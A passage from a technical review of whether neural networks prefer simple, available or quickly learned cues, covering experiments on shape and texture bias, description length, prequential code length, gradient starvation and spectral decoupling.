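These tests suggest that current vision models lean towards shape. Of the models in the table, CLIP comes closest to people. Kim and colleagues built a new benchmark that presents shapes and textures separately and scores how highly the network ranks the right label among all its classes. It gives the standard ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, which is practically neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. All six models they tested from two large pretrained families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. However, the benchmark measures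 how well a network recognises each cue by itself, and the cue it recognises better may not be the one it relies on when the two conflict.

An image classifier's preference for shape or texture shifts with crops, blur and subject matter, so it is poor evidence for any fixed ranking of the two cues by simplicity. To test a ranking, experimenters need images in which they control how well each cue predicts the label.

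### Decodability before training

Hermann and Lampinen created the Trifeature dataset, which contains 100,000 images. Each image shows one object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and there are 100 versions of every combination. The shape occupies a square of 128 by 128 pixels, while a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to identify the texture. They fitted linear readouts to the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks and, in both, recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. They could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

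They then trained networks on images in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape when those two cues competed, and shape was much more decodable than texture when those two did. The less decodable cue was sometimes even less decodable than it had been in the untrained network. In both architectures, therefore, the order of decodability before training predicted the order after training.

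This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment compared only two pairs of cues, neither of which set colour against texture, and the outcome was itself a decoding score. Hermann and Lampinen did not test these networks on conflicting cues, so the experiment shows which cue the networks represented more strongly but only suggests which one they used.

The order also puts shape ahead of texture, whereas the same two architectures appeared to prefer texture on the images of Geirhos and colleagues. "Shape" and "texture" are broad labels, and a measure of simplicity has to apply to particular cues in particular images. On Navon figures, for example, both the large and the small letters are readily decodable from an untrained AlexNet, so decodability would predict no strong preference. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on these figures with only one of the letters as the label. An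 experiment in which the two letters competed as cues would have been a useful check.

They did measure reliance in a task without images. Each input had 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy cue that a linear rule could read, and the other 16 carried a hard cue based on "exclusive or". The hard cue was right 90 per cent of the time, and the easy cue's accuracy varied from 50 to 100 per cent. To measure reliance on one cue, they tested the network on data in which the other cue carried no information.

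The network used the hard cue when the easy one was nearly useless, so it could learn the hard cue from the 256 training examples. Yet it already relied more on the easy cue when that cue was right only 80 per cent of the time. The easy cue was also more decodable before training, so decodability predicted reliance even when the more decodable cue was less predictive. A count of linear pieces would have predicted the same result, and average sensitivity and formula length probably would have too.

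### Changing a cue's strength without changing the rule

The 2023 experiments by Hermann and colleagues on predictivity and availability separate one property from the rest, namely the strength of a cue's signal. The hidden number z behind each cue follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, where y is the label (+1 or −1), and the sign of z is the cue's prediction. The cue's predictivity is then

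Pr(y = sign(z)) = ½ · [1 + erf(μ/√2)],

where erf is the error function from statistics. A μ of about 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90 per cent, and a μ of about 1.04 gives 85 per cent. In the basic version, the network's input is

x = α₁z₁w₁ + α₂z₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions in the input space. Increasing α₁ strengthens the first cue's signal but never changes its sign, so availability changes while predictivity stays the same.

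The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error, makes the same decisions whatever the values of α, which set the scale of each cue, because rescaling a cue loses no information. A network is therefore biased if it relies more on a cue as that cue's α increases. This bias led networks to overuse a cue with 64 times the signal of a more predictive cue.

Both cues in these experiments are linear. Each needs one threshold, each has the same short rule up to a constant, and a linear readout of the raw input can recover both exactly. The number of pieces, the description length and the linear decodability from the input therefore all predict that networks will rely on the two cues equally, but the networks relied much more on the cue with the larger signal. The experiments don't rule out that the stronger cue is easier to decode from an untrained network's hidden layers.

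The bias depends on nonlinear units. Networks whose hidden units only pass on a weighted sum were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias, whether they were ReLU units, which output zero when the sum is negative, or tanh units, whose output levels off when the sum is large. The bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers.

They also derived the effect for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities between inputs, approximates the training of such a network. They calculated how the learned function responds when one rescales each cue. In a linear network, the response is equally large for both cues. In a ReLU network, the response to cue 1 minus the response to cue 2 has the same sign as

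α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂².

The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of signal strength and class separation. By this formula, a cue with 85 per cent predictivity overtakes one with 90 per cent once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel and assumes very little variation within each class, and the difference between the responses first appears in the ninth derivative. The formula can therefore indicate which cue the network favours, but not how strongly.

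In images, the area a cue covers can act as its signal strength. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object, and with a size ratio of four it did so even when the larger object was less predictive. The textured backgrounds of the cue-conflict images may have favoured texture in the same way.

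The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99 per cent and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Networks trained to predict whether a face was labelled attractive were also too sensitive to whether the person was smiling.

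Hermann and colleagues infer from this excess sensitivity that the background is more available than the bird. That inference alone is close to circular, but a further experiment avoids the problem because they specified what should make the background less available before they measured the effect. They enlarged the birds, deleted patches of the background or removed its colour, and each change made the networks more accurate on the conflicting images.

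### Decoding a trained network

Researchers who study the activations of a trained network often assume that a cue which dominates the representation also matters most to the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by removing the competition. They gave their networks a separate output for each cue, so that the networks had to compute every one. In the simplest case, the input had 32 bits, the easy cue was the value of a single bit, and the hard cue was the parity of four others. The network learned both perfectly. They then measured the share of the variance in its last hidden layer that each cue explained:

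R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activations from the cue) / (total variance).

The follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, reports that the easy cue explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard cue around 5 per cent.

Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless found that shifting the activations along one cue's direction could flip all the network's answers for that cue without changing its answers for the other. The shift needed was smaller for the hard cue. A cue's share of the variance is therefore a poor measure of its importance to the output.

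Learning order accounts for part of the imbalance. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear cue in more than one way. For example, it can compute "exclusive or" as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns of activation, so the variance due to the computation spreads over more directions.

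Even within a network's representations, the simpler cue does not always dominate. On images of single objects, colour accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without skip connections. In ResNets, which have them, shape accounted for the most, although these networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

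Decoding accuracy after training does not reliably show which cue a network uses either. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with centre crops and fitted linear readouts to its convolutional layers. The readouts recovered the shape in cue-conflict images with 77.9 per cent accuracy and the texture with 65.6 per cent. Yet the network itself followed texture more often than shape, with a shape score of 37.5 per cent. In Hermann and Lampinen's binary task, the easy cue could also be decoded fairly well even when it did not predict the label. A failure to decode may be more informative, since in that task the hard cue could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it.

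Fel and colleagues looked for a link between complexity and reliance in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the last hidden layer, and defined the complexity of a feature z as

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I(f_ℓ(x) → z), summed over the n layers,

where f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and I for the amount of information about z that a linear probe can recover from them. A feature is simple if a probe can already read it in the early layers. Detectors of lines and of colours such as those of grass and sky scored as simple, and detectors of ears and other structured parts scored as complex.

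The complex features tended to matter less to the network's decisions, as a simplicity bias would imply. But the important features became decodable at earlier layers during training, so their importance may have made them simple by this measure, rather than the reverse. A correlation in the finished network does not show which came first.

Decodability before training does not have this problem, and it predicted the favoured cue in the Trifeature pairs and the binary task, where one cue was clearly more decodable than the other. It is less useful when both cues are fully decodable. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard cue, using labels that both cues predicted equally well. The original output layer had decoded both cues linearly and almost without error, so decodability did not predict a preference.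 When the cues were highly predictive, the new classifiers still relied much more on the easy one, which accounted for more of the variance in the representations. As with the rescaled cues, signal strength seems to have determined which cue the classifiers favoured.

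## Experiments that measure description length

Experimenters can measure a cue's decodability with a linear readout and set its signal strength with a multiplier, but they have no comparable tool for description length, the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Hubinger's argument about learned goals starts from this notion of simplicity. The few studies that test it use a measurable proxy for description length, and how much each one shows depends on the proxy.

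### Why direct tests are rare

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Finding a 200-bit program for a rule therefore shows only that the rule's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 200 bits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a computable version that considers only programs within fixed limits on time and memory. Its value falls towards the true Kolmogorov complexity as the limits rise, but the number of candidate programs doubles with every extra bit of length.

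Program length depends on the programming language for visual cues too. For example, shape has a much shorter program in a language with a built-in edge detector. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, mentions this dependence as the main limitation of the theory, because on finite data one can choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity.

Most natural cues also have no written program to measure. Nobody has written down a rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a cow. Any program that did this would be an image classifier, and its length would depend on how many mistakes it was allowed to make. Grammar is a partial exception, since researchers can write grammars out in full and compare their posterior probabilities.

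### The smallest network that fits a cue

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used network size as a stand-in for description length. Their images showed a triangle, square or ellipse on a black background. Each of three classes had its own colour, shape, scale and range of orientations, so all four cues predicted every training label perfectly, while position varied at random. The test images covered all 81 combinations of the cues' values. The researchers scored each network four times, treating a different cue as the correct answer each time. A network that follows colour alone scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent, the same as guessing, for each of the other cues.

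The researchers trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer ten times each. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. In the fully connected network and the transformer, performance on the other cues was at chance, so the researchers could not rank those cues. They therefore repeated the experiment with colour varying at random, and all three architectures relied most on scale, then shape, then orientation.

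To measure complexity, Scimeca and colleagues defined the complexity of a cue as that of the simplest function that reproduces its labels almost without error:

K(cue) = min { K(f) : the loss of f on the cue's labels is below δ }.

They then replaced K(f) with a count of parameters. For each cue, they trained ResNet20s of different widths and took the smallest one with a training error below 1 per cent.

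| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network | Rank in preference | Rank in basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the four cues by parameter count gives the same order as ranking them by preference. There are 24 possible orders, so a measure unrelated to preference would match by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The counts came from ResNet20 but predicted the preferences of two other architectures, which is some evidence that they measure a property of the cues and not just of ResNet20.

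Scimeca and colleagues ranked only these four cues, all in one set of artificial images. They also trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age agreed. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but the researchers did not measure how complex these cues were. No combination of the three seemed to account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training distribution, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

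A parameter count found by training can be much larger than a cue requires. Networks of every width the researchers tried failed on the orientation labels, perhaps because a small solution exists but training could not find it. Shaw and colleagues give an example of training missing a small solution. They built a transformer by hand to compute the parity of a bit string, and its weights took about 870 bits to encode. When they trained a transformer from random weights to have a short encoding under the same code, it fitted the training data perfectly but needed 2.8 million bits. Using the trained network to measure parity's complexity would overstate it by a factor of more than 3,000.

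The coloured shapes allow a more direct check, which Scimeca and colleagues did not try. A few lines of code can read the colour from any pixel that isn't black, and an experimenter could write programs for the other three cues in the same language.

### How often random weights give simple functions

Scimeca and colleagues explain the match by volume. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and if most of them follow colour, training will probably end at one that does. The theory behind this comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They consider a network with randomly drawn weights and apply a general bound on the probability P(f) that it computes a function f:

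P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

Here K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The upper bound on a function's probability decreases as the function becomes more complex.

The bound holds because any common function has a short description. To describe f, one can specify the architecture and how weights are drawn, rank all functions from most to least common, and give f's rank. At most 1/P(f) functions can be at least as common as f, so its rank is at most 1/P(f) and takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to state. Therefore K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. The constant covers the description of the architecture, so the bound is informative only for functions much more complex than the architecture.

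Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven binary inputs, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and a sample would practically never contain the same one twice. In samples of up to ten billion random networks, the rth most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in about one network in 89. A standard compression method could considerably shorten the output tables of all the common functions.

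This evidence does not single out description length, because a function's frequency also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean formula and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. The bound also sets only an upper limit on frequency, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but a function with a short program may be rare too.

Going from random networks to trained ones also requires assuming that gradient descent finds each solution that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to its volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this assumption informal. If gradient descent moves towards some solutions faster than others, volume alone will not predict where it stops.

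Scimeca and colleagues looked directly for differences in volume. They took a ResNet20 trained to follow one cue, moved its weights a given distance in a random direction, and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. A cue's basin of attraction is the region of weights from which training leads to a network that follows that cue. They judged this basin to be larger when they could move the weights farther before the retrained network stopped following the cue.

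Colour had by far the largest basin, and networks that started from the other cues' solutions gradually switched to colour as the moves grew. But shape had a larger basin than scale, even though the networks preferred scale, which also needed a smaller network. For this pair, only parameter count predicts the preference correctly. The basin test covers only the area around known solutions, so it may misjudge the total volume. Even so, the one pair for which volume and parameter count make different predictions counts against the proposed mechanism.

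The evidence from flatness was similarly mixed. The loss rose more steeply around orientation solutions than around colour solutions, as expected if colour solutions fill more space. When the researchers connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of networks that all fitted the training data, the networks followed colour until close to the orientation end. In the face images, however, the loss rose most steeply around gender solutions, even though age was the least preferred cue.

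### Rules inferred from a handful of examples

In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) measured description length with prequential code length, a learner's total loss when it predicts each label before training on it. They trained networks to turn one string of symbols into another, using as few as one example.

In one task, each of the four training inputs had a middle symbol with four copies of one symbol on either side. For example, the correct output for aaaabaaaa was b. A network could learn to output either the middle symbol or the fifth symbol. Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the first rule hierarchical, because the string has a nested structure, and the second linear. Strings with more or fewer copies on each side are conflict tests. For example, given aaaaabaaaaa, the hierarchical rule outputs b and the linear rule outputs a.

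To score a rule, the researchers labelled the new strings according to it and computed the code length of the enlarged dataset. The training examples always came first, followed by the new examples in blocks of four. After each block, they retrained the network from its starting weights. The table gives the code lengths in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the share of 100 runs in which the network followed a rule on every new string.

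| Network | Hierarchical: code length | Linear: code length | Hierarchical: runs | Linear: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.84 | 35.04 | 69% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention | 26.32 | 57.20 | 30% | 0% |
| LSTM without attention | 31.04 | 61.84 | 5% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 202.64 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |

The transformer and the LSTMs (networks that read a string one symbol at a time) favoured the hierarchical rule, and the convolutional network favoured the linear one. Description length measured in a fixed programming language, or in any other way that ignores the learner, cannot explain this difference because it ranks the two rules the same way for every network. In Python, `s[4]` gives the fifth symbol of a string s and `s[len(s)//2]` gives the middle one, so the linear rule has the shorter program, and a preference for short programs would predict only the convolutional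 network's choice. Another language might make the hierarchical rule's program shorter, but a preference for short programs would then mispredict the convolutional network's choice.

These experiments used dropout, which randomly switched off each unit half of the time during training. With much less dropout, the learners shifted towards the linear rule.

In another task, the rule that LSTMs without attention learned depended on the length of the training example. Each network saw a single example, a string of a's paired with a string of b's of the same length, and could learn either to count the a's or to produce the same output every time. After an example of length 40, every LSTM without attention counted. After an example of length 10, none did, and the constant rule had the shorter code (48.67 nats, against 88.27 for counting). In Python, the two rules are `'b'*len(s)` and `'b'*40`,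 and replacing 40 with 10 does not change the length of either program. Transformers and convolutional networks gave the constant output at every length.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a learner is more likely to follow the rule with the shorter description. The difficulty is that their measure partly contains the result it is supposed to predict. Suppose that all the new examples go in one block. The network that encodes them has then trained only on the ambiguous examples, and the code length, apart from a constant, is

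L = −Σ log p(the rule's output | input), summed over the new inputs.

This code length is the trained network's test loss when the rule supplies the answers. It is low if the network already answers as the rule does, so saying that the network follows the rule with the shorter code would be circular. Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out this equivalence to show how their measure relates to older ones.

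Smaller blocks add some information, because the later blocks show how quickly the network learns a rule from examples that follow it. But a network trained only on the ambiguous examples still encodes the first new block. The 0.00 nats for the convolutional network and the linear rule is therefore largely the same finding as the 100 per cent in the last column. To make a real prediction, an experimenter has to measure each rule's code length on separate data, without the ambiguous training set.

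Another of their tasks suggests that such a prediction should include the number of training examples. The networks learned a translation for each of 40 words, and also saw some of the words preceded by "thrice", which meant repeating the translation three times. With six "thrice" examples, the convolutional network's code was shorter for a rule that ignored "thrice" before any word not paired with it in training (29.66 nats against 131.63 for the general rule). With 24 examples, the code was shorter for the general rule (13.75 against 84.55). A memorising learner has to store each "thrice" example as a separate exception, so its description grows with the data, while the description of the general rule stays the same length. The transformer, however, favoured memorising even with 36 examples.

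### When a longer rule pays for itself

Marty and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. For N training examples, the expected length of their two-part code is

C(N) = L + N·h,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and h is the average number of bits per label that remain once the rule has made its prediction. If a cue predicts one of two labels correctly with probability p, whichever label it points to, then

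h = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

Suppose that cue 1 has the shorter rule and cue 2 predicts the labels better, so that L₁ < L₂ and h₁ > h₂. Cue 2 gives the shorter total when L₂ + N·h₂ < L₁ + N·h₁, which means that N must exceed

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (h₁ − h₂).

For example, a colour cue that is right 75 per cent of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and a shape cue that is always right leaves none. If the rule for shape is 1,000 bits longer than the rule for colour, the best cue changes from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. The switch comes earlier if the colour cue is less reliable and later if the rule for shape is longer. The same calculation gives the effect of disambiguating examples in bits. If both cues are always right, neither leaves any uncertainty, so no amount of data justifies the longer rule. An experiment with equally predictive cues therefore tests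 only the part of the theory that concerns L.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on small images of handwritten digits. The network had to determine whether each digit was five or higher. In the first test, the digit always indicated the correct answer and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time, as in the example. As the theory predicts, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more.

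The second test used a watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right-hand edge of the image. The images were split into two equal groups. Red meant "five or higher" in one group and "below five" in the other, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each group took its watermarks from its own set of 50 random patterns, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the group and read every label from the colour. The digit was easier to learn but was right only 85 per cent of the time, because the researchers had flipped some labels. Reliance on the digit peaked at medium dataset sizes, then fell with more data as the networks learned to use the watermarks, even though the digit would have remained valid on images from elsewhere.

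Marty and colleagues estimated L from each cue's loss curve with the other cues shuffled. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* treats this method as a heuristic and recommends a more rigorous measure, which compares a trained teacher network with a student that learns from it. The loss-curve estimates were still good enough to predict the switch points. Marty and colleagues varied the cues' reliability and the number of watermark patterns, and for each setting they compared the predicted N* with the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

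The correlation between the predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. Predicting a number is a more demanding test than ranking four cues. However, the test covered only one kind of image and one kind of network, with two fully connected hidden layers. The networks also changed cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump. This mismatch probably arises because each of the theory's candidate rules uses a single kind of cue, while a real network can mix them.

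A related trade-off between loss and complexity appears in transformers that learn from examples in their input. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained networks on sequences such as draws of balls from one of D urns. A network could memorise the D urns or generalise by treating every possible mixture of balls as a candidate. Networks memorised when D was small and generalised when it was large. At medium values, they generalised first and memorised after longer training. The researchers predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly from the loss and complexity of the two strategies, including in conditions they had not used for fitting. They fitted three parameters to the networks' behaviour, so the result supports the trade-off more than it supports any particular measure of complexity.

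### How much of the prediction is learning speed

Adding the two parts of the code that Marty and colleagues used shows how close their theory comes to the speed account. Let ℓ(n) be the loss per label of a network trained on n examples of a single cue. The estimated length of the rule after N examples is the sum of ℓ(n) − ℓ(N) over all n up to N, and the labels cost N·ℓ(N). The final loss cancels:

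Σₙ [ℓ(n) − ℓ(N)] + N·ℓ(N) = Σₙ ℓ(n).

The total is the area under the cue's whole learning curve, assuming that the cue gives the same loss on shuffled and original data. Marty and colleagues also allow partly trained versions of each rule, such as a crude digit detector, but as long as the loss keeps falling, none has a lower total than the version trained on all N examples. Their theory therefore predicts that a network given N examples relies on the cue that would produce the smaller total loss if the network learned each cue separately.

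The learning curves come from separate training runs, and the networks could have behaved differently when the cues competed, so the prediction is not circular in the way that a one-block code is. But the description length is measured only from the course of learning, so the prediction's success also supports some version of the view that learning speed determines which cue a network relies on.

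The two accounts predict switches at different values of N. A plain speed account might say that a network relies on whichever cue has the lower loss at N, so the switch would come where the two learning curves cross. The description-length account puts the switch later, where the areas under the curves become equal, because the better cue must first make up for its slow start. Marty and colleagues could compare the two accounts using the learning curves they needed for their predictions, but they do not report the comparison.

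Speed can also mean the number of training steps instead of the number of examples, and Paren shows that the two can differ widely. A small transformer was trained on a parity rule for 18-bit strings. With 10,000 training steps, its test accuracy was 76 per cent after training on 8,000 examples and 50 per cent, which is chance, after training on 80,000. When the number of steps grew with the data, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy. The same rule in the same architecture would therefore have very different prequential code lengths under the two training schedules.

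### Rule lengths fixed in advance

In Paren's data, unlike in the other studies, the experimenter can also set a cue's complexity without training a network. Each cue is a block of d bits, and its value is the parity of a randomly chosen half of them. The cues' programs differ only in the choice of half, which takes log₂ of the number of possible halves to specify. That is 6.1 bits for d = 8, 8.0 bits for d = 10 and 13.7 bits for d = 16. Because the choice is random, no programming language can describe it in fewer bits on average.

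In one experiment, five weak cues were each right 60 per cent of the time and one strong cue was always right. A fully connected network and a transformer both fitted 8,000 training examples almost perfectly. But when each weak cue had four or six bits, neither network learned to use the strong cue properly if it had ten bits or more.

A two-part code with these rule lengths predicts the opposite. If the weak cues err independently, all five together leave at least 0.85 bits of each label undetermined, or about 6,800 bits over the whole training set. The strong cue leaves nothing undetermined, and stating which half of its ten bits to use takes 8 bits. Even with a few dozen more bits to specify that the rule is a parity and where its block begins, the strong cue should give the shorter code after about a hundred examples. The networks instead memorised thousands of labels, much as networks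 did in the noisy slab experiment of Shah and colleagues.

Paren tested an 8-bit cue that was right 85 per cent of the time against a second cue of 6 to 12 bits with varying predictivity. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better predictor in every case. This agrees with the general idea that more data lets a network use a more complex cue, but the amount of data needed is far larger than the length of the written rule would suggest. That amount presumably reflects how many examples a network needs to find a parity at all, which a prequential code would measure.

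All the successful replacements therefore depend on the learner. The parameter counts come from training one family of networks, and the two code lengths come from training the same kind of network whose choice of cue they should explain. The only length fixed in advance predicts the switch point badly. A preference for short programs may still exist, but these experiments have not separated it from a preference for what a given network learns easily.

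Recent theoretical work tries to connect the two from the other side, by showing that the weights themselves can measure program length. Shaw and colleagues prove that one can define a code for a transformer's weights so that the shortest total description of any dataset approaches the best two-part code based on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, as the transformer grows. Musat proves a similar result for weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. If the only possible weights are −1, 0 and 1, the smallest number of non-zero weights with which such a network can compute a function f approaches

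K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight also carries information.

Both results describe the best possible weights, not the weights that training finds, and the parity example of Shaw and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. Musat also asked whether random weights in looped transformers favour short programs, as the volume explanation requires. When weights are drawn independently and networks grow ever larger, either small weight norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces output. So in these architectures, the link between small weights and short programs does not by itself show that short programs fill most of the weight space.

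## Learning speed and gradient starvation

The main rival to the simplicity accounts holds that a network comes to rely on whichever cue lowers the loss first. Once the loss is low, little error remains to drive further learning, so the network learns slower cues weakly or not at all. On this view, complexity matters only because complex cues usually take longer to learn.

### Two equally simple cues

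A model with two inputs and no hidden layer is enough to show the effect. The label y is +1 or −1, the strong cue is the input 3y, and the weak cue is the input y. Each cue predicts every label with a single threshold. The model's output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Training minimises the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = yf = 3w₁ + w₂ is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. Gradient descent then changes the weights at the rates

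dw₁/dt = 3r and dw₂/dt = r, with r = 1 / (1 + exp(m)).

The error term r starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. Because w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂, the strong cue contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the output and the weak cue contributes w₂. The model therefore follows the strong cue on a conflict test, by a ratio of 9 to 1. The strong cue's larger amplitude increases both its learned weight and its input at test time. If both cues had the same amplitude at test time, the ratio would be 3 to 1.

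Both weights depend on the same error term, so progress on one cue slows the other. In gradient starvation, the strong cue reduces the error and leaves the model less signal from which to learn the weak cue. After 10 units of time the margin is about 4.6, of which the weak cue supplies 0.46. Trained alone for the same time, the weak cue would have supplied 2.2, and the error would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

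In this model, starvation limits the size of the weak cue's contribution but doesn't cause the 9 to 1 ratio, which holds from the first step. With an extra layer, the ratio grows during training. If each weight is the product of two weights that both start at 0.01, the weights grow exponentially, at a rate three times as high for the strong cue. By the time the strong cue contributes 5 to the output, the error is below 1 per cent and the weak cue contributes about 0.003. A threefold difference in amplitude has produced a nearly 2,000-fold difference in contribution, with little error left to reverse it. The speed account can therefore explain why networks sometimes ignore a cue completely, as they did in the slab experiments.

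The example depends on both cues always predicting the label. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, where cues were sometimes wrong, linear networks showed little bias towards the stronger cue. With such data, the loss has its minimum at finite weights, where a smaller weight exactly offsets a larger amplitude. A linear model that trains for long enough reaches this minimum whichever cue it learned first.

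### Coupled errors and spectral decoupling

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe an effect of cue frequency. In the paper's simplified setting, one cue appears in every example and another in only some, and the common cue slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general theory based on cue strength.

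"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" analyzes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows hold the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, one row for each training example. Multiplying each row by its example's label and taking the singular value decomposition of the result gives USVᵀ. Each column of V is a "feature", the matching entry of S is its strength, and U records how much of each feature each example contains. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 weakens the trained network's response to feature 2.

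Every example i has its own error term αᵢ. Collected in a row α, with weight decay λ and learning rate η, the error terms follow

dα/dt = η · [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) · α U S² Uᵀ].

The matrix U S² Uᵀ couples the examples. If each feature occurs in only one example, the matrix is diagonal, so each example's error evolves independently and no starvation occurs. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that a slight overlap between two features is enough for the stronger to starve the weaker.

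These features are mathematical directions and need not match the cues the experimenter has in mind. In the amplitude example, all training examples are identical apart from their sign, so the decomposition finds only one feature, which mixes both cues. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" in this theory does not separate predictivity from availability.

In the first experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift that let a straight line separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not bring the curved boundary back. This result fits gradient starvation and a preference for simple rules equally well, because the shift also made a linear rule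 sufficient.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−yf)) + (λ/2) · Σ f².

With this penalty, the matrix U S² Uᵀ drops out of the equation, so the errors no longer affect each other. In practice, the network can't keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident on examples it already gets right. The penalty would not help in the amplitude example, because it changes both gradients by the same factor and leaves their ratio at 9 to 1. It can change the balance only if examples differ in the cues they contain.

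Pezeshki and colleagues tested their penalty, spectral decoupling, on coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong for the digit, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75 per cent. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7 per cent and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network given only greyscale images. On coloured images without digits, both the ordinary and the penalised network followed colour and scored 9.4 per cent, so the penalised network had still learned colour. Its predictions from colour were less confident, which allowed the digit to outweigh colour. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test distribution, so the result shows that it can shift reliance from colour to the digit, but not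 that it would do so without access to that distribution.

One experiment used photographs of celebrities, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training set. A variant of the penalty with four settings to tune raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent.

### Why large margins favour shortcuts

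Gradient starvation explains why a slowly learned cue falls behind, but not why it fails to catch up when the quickly learned cue is sometimes wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in a linear model. The input contained a shortcut of amplitude 10 that was right 90 per cent of the time, a stable cue of amplitude 1 that was always right, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy was below 40 per cent on data where the shortcut was wrong 90 per cent of the time.

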